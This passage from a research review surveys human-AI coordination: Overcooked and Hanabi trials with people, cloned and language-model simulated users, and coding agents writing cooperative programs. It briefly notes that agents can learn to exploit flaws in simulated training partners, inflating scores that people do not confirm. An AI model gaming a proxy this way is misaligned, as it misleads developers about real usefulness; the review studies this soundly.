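| Liang and colleagues | 80 | 2 | 1 | Better in both, with steering |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | 2 | 1 | Better in 1 of 2 |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 5, one per kitchen | Better in all 5 |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 3 | 3, one per kitchen | Better in 2 of 6 settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2, one per person | 1 | Better in both |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 59 | 1 | 20 | Not tested |

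Agents trained only with themselves do worse with people than with their own copies. Carroll and colleagues found this, and McDonald and Gonzalez found it again seven years later with new software. Several teams, using different methods, have found that training with better-chosen partners can greatly raise an agent's score with people. People's opinion of a partner depends on more than the score, as the Hanabi trial first showed and later trials confirmed.

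The trials do not support a similar ranking of the newest methods. GOAT, state blocking, the steering agent and CECP each came out ahead in at least some kitchens, in trials that their own developers ran. No trial has compared any two of the four. The maximum-entropy agent appears in all five comparisons, but each team trained its own version, so it is not a consistent baseline. The exact percentages are even less informative, because results vary so much from one kitchen to another.

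The trials also provide little evidence about what happens after the first few minutes. With one short game per agent, a person has hardly any time to work out what the agent is doing, let alone settle on a convention with it. This favours agents that are useful immediately over agents that become more useful as people get used to them. The participants were also mostly young: 83% were 37 or younger in Liang and colleagues' trial, all were between 20 and 35 in Sheng and Paleja's, and the median age was 28.5 in Zhang and colleagues'. An older person who moves slowly and has never played a video game might need a very different partner.

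It is also unclear how much of the score comes from cooperation. None of the recent trials reports what each agent would have delivered if its human partner had stood still, which would show how much it could do alone. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can make soup alone, so scoring requires cooperation. State blocking scored highest there with people, which is better evidence of teamwork than a lead in an open kitchen. The steering agent's advantage there was significant with two people but not with one.

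Everyone in these kitchens wanted the same soup delivered as fast as possible, and the agents had trained on exactly that reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant has a harder task because it must work out what a person is building. Someone cooking at home may want to go slowly, try something new or do the enjoyable part themselves, as the people in Cramped Room perhaps did when they took over the deliveries. An agent trained to maximise soup deliveries would treat all of these as mistakes.

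## Simulated people in training and testing

The agents in these trials had done nearly all their practice with programs. Zhang and colleagues trained their CECP cooperator for 3 billion steps in 256-step episodes, or nearly 12 million games, far more than anyone could ask people on Prolific to play. People also learn, tire and leave, so researchers can't rerun a trial unchanged when a new method appears. They use human proxies instead, as both training and test partners. An agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the proxy during training, and the same flaw can cause the wrong agent to rank first in testing.

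### Copying recorded play

The simplest proxies come from behaviour cloning, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes as learning a direct mapping from observations to actions. Developers record people playing, then train a network to predict each recorded action from the situation the player was in. Training minimises

average of −log P(action the person took | situation)

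which falls as the network gives more probability to what people actually did. The network then plays by acting on its own predictions.

Simulated people can be trained on very few recordings. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* used recordings of Mechanical Turk workers, with 12 to 17 usable games in each of the five standard Overcooked kitchens. The researchers split the recordings in two and trained a clone on each half, using one as a training partner and the other for testing. Zhang and colleagues built their proxies from the same recordings seven years later. A high score with an Overcooked proxy may therefore mean only that an agent works well with a small number of people who played online in 2019.

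A clone can predict people well and still play terribly, because its errors compound. Suppose two clones play a game of 65 turns, and each turn has a 1% chance of a move that no person would make. If play returned to normal right after each one, a game would contain 0.65 such moves on average. But the recordings contain no examples of how people play after such a move, so the clones may not recover. If they play badly from the first such move until the end, the average game contains about 17.5 bad turns.

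### The Hanabi proxies

In Hanabi, three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* is a benchmark built on 147,621 human games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. Two clones trained on the two-player games predicted people's moves correctly 66% and 71% of the time. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the more accurate clone failed more often. The three-player clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of games.

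The challenge's designers repaired the clones with further training. Each proxy starts as a copy of a clone and then plays with itself to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting away from the clone:

loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(clone ‖ proxy)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the proxy gives little probability to moves that the clone favours, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Self-play gives the proxy practice in situations missing from the recordings, and the penalty discourages it from developing a private code. Without the penalty, the resulting agents were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. Earlier work on the board game Diplomacy combined the same idea with planning (searching ahead through possible moves).

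The repaired proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games, and the two-player ones averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves. Their accuracy in predicting people's moves fell to 63%, though the actual move was among their two most probable ones 82% of the time. They gave hints about as often as people do. A proxy could match people on all these averages and still differ from them in rare situations. The designers acknowledge that they have not yet tested the proxies in games with real people, which would be the ultimate validation.

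Teams that enter the challenge may train on 3,079 released games. They register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games against the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies, and the small release favours methods that need little human data. The first results were:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
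|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone repaired by self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
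| Plain clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies with each other | All games | 22.76 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each setting. The best two-player agent used no human data. The plain clone predicted people's moves in unseen games better than any other entrant but had the lowest score, so predicting people and playing well with them are different skills. More data would help. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.59 with two players, although it had an advantage because the proxies learned from the same games.

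### What a clone leaves out

Fukushima and Puphal tested which human conventions a clone keeps. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and a control clone on a similar number of games played by the level 5 off-belief agent. They registered their predictions before training. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired each clone with the level 5 agent and measured only the clone's plays.

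The human clone had learned the commonest convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint to that card, its convention gap (how much less often plays fail than the literal hints predict) was 59.9 points, about the same as level 5's. It had lost the conventions that set people apart:

| Card played | People's gap | Clone's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint to a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
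| Right after a rank hint to a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, which no hint has touched | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, which no hint has touched | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone did play cards that no hint had touched, but at the wrong moments. When it played its newest card this way, the play failed 95.5% of the time. Each of the two kinds of such plays in the table makes up only about 1% of the plays in the human games, so a clone has few examples to learn from.

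The comparison probably overstates what cloning loses. The human figures come from games with other people, who meant something by their indirect hints, and level 5 seldom does. A person in the clone's place might also have read meaning into hints that had none. The control clone did preserve most of its source's conventions, but it was playing with the agent it had copied, so that result isn't conclusive.

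These results also do not show that the challenge's own proxies have the same fault. The proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and had the extra training. The control clones also came closer to their source as the data grew from 1,858 games to 20,000. We don't yet know whether the proxies can recognise a finesse, which matters for anyone who wants to use them to test an agent's grasp of human conventions.

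### Language models as users

Developers usually test a conversational assistant by having a language model play the user. The benchmark τ-bench does this for customer service. One model gets instructions for a customer's request, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent under test tries to resolve it within the company's rules.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models simulate the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

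The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In the air purifier task, the person gave a name and postcode without explanation and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered the details and finished in three. In another task, when the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the person repeated that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and let the agent continue.

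Zhou and colleagues combined these differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

With M = 49 and H = 15, for example, politeness scores about 47. The index averages the scores for four such groups of behaviours with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

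These models are no longer the newest, but within the study, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Instructions didn't help either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

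Training simulated users on real conversations seems a more natural remedy, but a low score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that user models trained this way make assistants look substantially worse, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specialised simulators, including one trained on real conversations. They attributed this to the simulators' trouble following task instructions. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

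Another weakness of the comparison is that the human participants were playing customers, with goals the researchers had assigned. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) objects that this fixes their willingness in advance, so a simulator could match everything about how they talk and still get a real customer's decision wrong. For example, someone who actually owns a disappointing air purifier may give up and keep it.

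Measures of realism are also hard to validate. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favouring one agent or approving broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores. Three sets of measures each caught five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural index from the customer service study caught none, but it was built for a different kind of task. The team's own measures caught all ten, which is less surprising because the team designed them after studying such failures. When the team applied these measures to six simulators, none was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users as a group and staying true to individual users.

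### How the simulator changes the assistant

A simulated user who is too easy to please does more harm in training than in testing, because in training the assistant adapts to it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, in conversations of up to five exchanges. The simulated user could see the goal of each conversation but the assistant could not, much as in an assistance game. Two other language models judged how well the assistant had served the user, and their scores were the reward.

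Only the simulator varied. All the simulators in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- A plain role-player, told to act as a user with a given goal.
- A role-player whose first message came from a real conversation.
- A role-player that also received a personality, such as being impatient.
- A fine-tuned simulator, trained on what people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

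Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better response. Three assistants took part:

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
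| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

People noticed no benefit from training the assistant with the plain role-player. Yet its score with that simulator, the usual measure, rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen a large improvement. Testing with a different simulator gave some warning. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, this assistant scored 72.9, while the one trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

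The other two role-players were not included in the trial with people. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, language-model judges preferred the assistant trained with personalities to the untrained one 61% of the time. The figure was 55% for the assistant trained with the plain role-player and 68% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model for the role-player did not significantly improve the result, but using one for the fine-tuned simulator raised the 68% to 75%, perhaps because a larger model can learn more from real conversations, and the role-player is not trained on any.

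The gain with people is modest, and it comes from a small assistant and three writing tasks. Still, the experiment tests whether people prefer the assistant trained with the proxy, which is what matters most about a proxy. The same question arises for the model of the human in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant.

### What a score without people can establish

Cross-play between an algorithm's own runs is the easiest test to run and still the main one in research on zero-shot coordination. Chirra and colleagues call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient. If two runs of a method can't work with each other, there is little reason to expect either to work reliably with a stranger. But the runs may all share a habit that doesn't suit other partners, as other-play's runs did in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results show how far a method's cross-play score can be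 from its scores with stand-ins for people. The last column gives scores with a bot that an enthusiast wrote to follow the H-Group conventions.

| Method | Other runs of the method | The challenge's proxies | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
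| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, told the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The bonus for randomness raised cross-play scores by almost nine points but did not improve scores with the proxies for people. The hybrid is a neural network that trains by self-play while learning to imitate a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the conventions. It did best with both proxies.

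A single proxy can mislead as well. Off-belief learning and Claude's programs without the conventions score about the same when paired with the challenge's proxies, but almost ten points apart when paired with the bot. Telling Claude the conventions greatly improved its programs' scores with the bot but didn't improve them with the proxies. The proxies and the bot are supposed to represent players from the same community, and only games with those players could show which represents them better.

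Good cross-play may not always be necessary when the partner is a person. Two agents that each wait for the other to choose a salad will fail together, as some did in Biswas and colleagues' kitchen, but either might do well with a person who likes to go first. Poor cross-play is a good reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that people can't work with the agents it produces.

How much a developer needs to test with people depends on the claim. A developer who claims only that separately trained agents can cooperate doesn't need to test with people. For a claim that one agent is better than another with real users, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The developer should report whether the agents rank the same in both tests. A result is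 more credible when several simulators agree, but the simulated users may all be too polite.

Checking a claimed success rate takes more data than checking a ranking. If the true rate is about 64%, 100 independent conversations will estimate it to within about 9 percentage points, and 495, the number in the customer service study, to within about 4. The simulator that overstated the success rate the most added 14 points, an error that would be clear with 495 conversations but only just detectable with 100.

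To support a claim that an assistant helps people get what they want, a study needs participants who want something of their own and are free to change their minds or walk away. Meeting this requirement is a bigger difficulty than the number of participants. Nobody in the Hanabi, Overcooked or customer service studies met it. The writers in Suh and colleagues' trial came closer, since they could at least choose their topic from a list.

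## Language models as unfamiliar partners

The game-playing agents described so far learned each game from scratch, so a red lever meant no more to them than a grey one. A language model has broad knowledge of human habits and can read a description of the task. In a stranger's kitchen, it could guess that the sharp knives are near the chopping board, and it could follow a note on the fridge. It can therefore use the shared labels that the usual zero-shot setting rules out.

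This helps only if both partners find the same things salient. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham who had answered multiple-choice questions in an earlier study. When asked to match a stranger's answer, the models agreed with one another about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose central options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. But these comparisons measure the chance that two members of the same group choose alike, so they don't show how often a model would match a person.

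### Arbitrary signals that look natural

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small cooperative games. In one, two agents have to pass each other in a narrow tunnel, a problem based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept giving way. In another, a bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long. Some models chose each move from a written description, while others wrote a program that played for them. Both kinds had instructions to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

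The models that played directly did badly at Cat and Dog, where Alice can remove the barrier for a safe 5 points or gamble on a light signal. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither meaning of the light was inherently better. It then reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, and turned on the light. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was the dog. Each model treated its arbitrary choice as one any sensible partner would share.

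Some models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two copies of it averaged −0.75 points. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 because they removed the barrier about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned on the light. It acted as if two copies must share a code, although it had no usable code.

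Changing the wording of the game also changed how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the barrier more often, but two smaller models that had played well, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to quit. Programs that matched signals to animals in alphabetical order were also fragile, because that order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

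Labels can also make coordination harder by giving players a second obvious choice. In a lever game, one lever had a higher payoff of 1.01 and another had a big red arrow. Either choice would work if everyone made it, but programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

More thinking doesn't reliably solve the problem. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini became more likely to imagine a shared convention, and its average in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the barrier 0% of the time at low effort and 74% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2, did so only 6% to 11% of the time. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) suggests one reason extra reasoning can hurt. Two people who meet in a corridor may collide again if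 each steps aside to avoid the other, but they will pass if one steps aside and the other walks straight on. In that paper's experiments, agents coordinated worse when their depths of reasoning about each other were mismatched, and an agent that adjusted its depth to its partner coordinated better.

### A short statement of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text that every developer could add to their agent's instructions. Under it, the agent should avoid any action that relies on a signal that could just as well have meant something else, or on roles that the players could swap. They tested the text in Cat and Dog with four models, using all 16 pairings of the models as Alice and Bob. Every pairing scored exactly 5 points in each of its five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games worked much less reliably.

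Only Alice needs the statement in this game, since any sensible Bob will name an animal he can see. If only Bob has it, he will probably quit when he sees the light, and the pair will get half a point.

The statement can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, partners have time to work out what a signal means. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points without the statement. With it, they averaged 50 because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round, but their rate of serious failures fell from 4% to zero.

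A third game has two equally good codes worth 10 points and a safe option worth 8. Without the statement, programs by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. With the statement, the average fell to 7.10. The convention was arbitrary under the game's rules, but the models shared it. A rule against arbitrary conventions therefore needs to account for which conventions partners already share, and the game's rules don't provide that information.

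Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such statements automatically, keeping those that improved scores. The resulting statement is about a third as long as the handwritten one and begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play more than the handwritten one did, and modestly improved the play of programs written by different models. Neither statement helped the models that played a small form of Hanabi directly.

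### Programs that improve through trial runs

In the same month, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results from coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Each agent received a description of a game and had up to two hours to write a program that could play it. The agent could run trial games but could not read the simulator's source code or search the internet. In these trials the program played only with itself, though the agent was told that the real aim was to do well with partners written independently. The finished program played without further help from the language model.

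Each model ran six times, with differently worded instructions, and produced six programs to pair with one another. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores in Overcooked V2. No earlier method had scored above 112 in cross-play in any kitchen.

| Kitchen | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
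| Grounded, simple | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The test-time kitchens are the most striking because the cooks have to work out what a signal means during the game. The programs keep a memory of past events. Chirra and colleagues found code in them that detects when a partner has stopped following a convention and then sets up a new one.

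Coding agents also set the record in Yokai, in which players peek at face-down cards and move them into groups. In a nine-card version with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. In a version where players have to remember the cards, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 there, but over only 25 games. Pairs of programs written by different companies' models also beat the best cross-play scores of earlier methods in both Yokai and Overcooked V2.

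A language model might do well on the benchmark because its training data described it, so Chirra and colleagues tested what the models could recall. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe how to coordinate in them. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model drew a kitchen's layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play and ordinary self-play agents scored 31 and 36. These scores are better evidence than the recall test, because a model can use information that it fails to recite. They rule out memorised solutions to the new kitchens, but the models could still have drawn on years of published work about Overcooked.

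### Why the two papers differ

The papers share two authors, Shashank Reddy Chirra and Jakob Foerster, and the later one addresses the conflict directly. Hayler and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote each program in one go. Chirra and colleagues repeated that procedure with three later models and compared the results with those from the full process. Each cell below gives the cross-play score for programs written in one go, then the score for programs revised after trial runs. GPT-5.6 Luna is the weakest model and GPT-6 Astra the strongest.

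| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo kitchen, simple | 56 / 85 | 88 / 174 | 151 / 191 |
| Grounded kitchen, ring | −346 / 105 | 111 / 133 | 138 / 150 |
| Test-time kitchen, simple | 26 / 8 | 69 / 155 | 119 / 155 |
| Test-time kitchen, wide | 14 / 4 | 101 / 202 | 185 / 177 |
| Hanabi | 7.0 / 13.2 | 15.7 / 18.7 | 18.9 / 19.4 |

Both changes matter. Even with a program written in one go, GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier learning method in nine of ten games, all except Hanabi. Revising the program raised the score in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and game. The coding tools alone contributed little, since an agent's first program, submitted before it saw any trial results, usually did worse than one written in one go.

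Newer models can still have this problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol played Cat and Dog directly, it gambled on the light in about nine out of ten games. Yet in the simple grounded kitchen, which poses a similar choice, programs it wrote in one go scored 130 with each other. The difference may come from the size of the penalty for avoiding a guess. Hayler and colleagues found that models strongly tended to avoid this penalty, which is half the reward for a correct guess when removing the barrier, but only a quarter of the reward for a correct soup when using the kitchen's button.

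The games also differ in how much partners reveal. In a single round of Cat and Dog, Bob gets one ambiguous signal and cannot correct a mistake. In Overcooked V2, a program can watch its partner for many steps and recover from a misunderstanding. Both papers paired programs from separate runs and from different models, so a "new partner" was mostly another program that a language model had written with the same aim. This is close to the narrow form of zero-shot coordination, in which every partner has prepared to meet strangers.

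Neither paper tested coding agents with trial runs on the nine small games. Trial runs might mislead agents there, because a program that signals with the light scores a perfect 10 with itself. An agent would have to distrust that score, as Chirra and colleagues instructed agents to do in their experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes went further and wrote alternative partners to test its program against. When Chirra and colleagues instead told agents to maximise the self-play score, the stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore makes a model better at whichever aim it is given, whether that is coordinating with unfamiliar partners or scoring well with itself.

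### Conventions supplied in words

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the first level of the H-Group conventions, with worked examples. One rule is that a hint can tell the recipient to play a particular card. For example, the red, green and blue stacks might have reached 3, the yellow stack 4 and the purple stack 2. If a partner then points out a single 4 to be played, it must be red, green or blue, since no other 4 can be played.

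The written conventions greatly improved scores with the bot that follows them:

| Model | Without the conventions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 |

The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The programs also learned the finesse, in which a player trusts a partner's odd hint and plays a card that no hint has described. In three-player games without the conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 0.35% of the situations that allowed one, and never completed it. With the conventions, they started one in 43% of those situations and completed it in 32%. The bot started one in 57% and completed it in 48%.

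The models could already recall most of these rules. In a quiz, they earned 83% to 89% of the points for recall, but only 42% to 75% for applying the rules to examples. The written rules may have helped partly by showing the agents which conventions to expect from their partner, and trial games let them check that their programs worked. Weaker models benefited less from the rules. When given the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 scored higher with the bot but lower in cross-play. The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse on both measures, and its cross-play score dropped from 13.2 to 0.9.

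The bot applies the manual's rules consistently, which makes it easier to work with than a person who learned from the same manual but may forget a rule, bend it or know only half of them. In the earlier comparison of proxies, the written conventions did not improve Claude Fable 5.1's results with the programs trained on human games. All the human-like partners in these experiments were bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

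### Partners who can talk

Strangers can usually talk to each other, which should make it much easier to agree on conventions. *The Collaboration Gap* tested this with 32 language models and small mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies could write anything to each other, but had to agree on each move. As a control, a single copy received both partial maps.

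Half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly alone, and most could also combine the two partial maps. Nearly all did clearly worse when two copies had to work together. In one failure, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), look the same either way, so neither copy noticed the mismatch, which one sentence stating the order would have prevented.

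The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating its starting position and asking for the missing squares. When it opened a game with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair covered 77% of the distance to the goal on average. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, they covered 62%. In one such game, o3 partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly helped two copies of the weaker model, but bringing o3 in later helped less.

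Later studies have found the same weakness in newer models. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same software, and their changes may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles that one model could solve alone. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when two copies had to share the information. Stronger models lost less, but even the best scored lower than they did alone.

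Sun and colleagues traced the failures more to conversation than to reasoning. Models made up facts that neither partner had, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine the two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding one instruction against each fault recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) also found that agents exchanged too little information. But sending more messages does not ensure success. In *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested four fairly small models on long group tasks, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, 44 per task, but came third with a success rate of 36%.

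None of these studies of conversation tested models as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the gap may have narrowed. They also paired models only with other models. When people use an assistant, they usually speak first, and their wording is often as loose as GPT-4.1 mini's was. "Put the knives on the left" is clear only if both know which way the other is facing, so a good assistant would sometimes have to ask which side the person means.

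## Assistance games when human and machine read actions differently

The optimal solution of an assistance game consists of one policy for each player. To find it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule with an action for each possible goal, such as "reach for the onions if you want soup and for the cheese if you want a pasta bake". The robot also knows the rule, so it can tell which goals fit the human's action.

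The pair earns its promised reward only if the human follows the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the solution might help people learn to teach robots better. Laidlaw and colleagues use a fixed human model, which avoids this problem only to the extent that people behave like the model.

### Why a person would teach

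Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why ignoring the robot isn't always the person's best policy. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

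Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 points and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.02 points, and the robot's output is worth about 4 points more. In the optimal pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

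In this game, a robot that expected no teaching would respond to each of the person's choices just as a robot that expected teaching would, so the person can get the whole benefit by changing only their own behaviour. In other games the robot has to change too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. In the optimal pair of strategies, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing is useful only if the robot realises that someone who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes.

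### Literal and pragmatic readings

These ways of acting and interpreting form a ladder, in which each policy responds to the one before it:

1. A literal human simply pursues the goal.
2. A literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
3. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot.
4. A pragmatic robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

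The ladder could continue indefinitely. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues instead look for an equilibrium, where the human's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of reading them fit each other. The human in their model follows the usual inverse-planning formula, except that the value of an action includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), this pair made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal human and a literal robot. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

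An assistance game may have more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue to ask for the red one works just as well if both players expect it. The convention problem therefore arises within assistance games too. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more salient option, but leave open how a robot should identify it.

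Their comparison also changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Malik and colleagues varied the human and the robot separately in a simulation with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe. Both robots assumed that the human made no mistakes.

| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
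| Pedagogic, some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

The results depended heavily on whether the human taught and almost not at all on whether the robot expected teaching. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human who makes no mistakes, so the pragmatic robot's four-point lead in the literal-human row is presumably noise. A literal robot that allowed for human mistakes did worse with pedagogic humans, at about 75%.

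### A walk on the pavement

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a human is literal or pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. Walking on the pavement is always acceptable, and the routes over grass and pavement are equally short.

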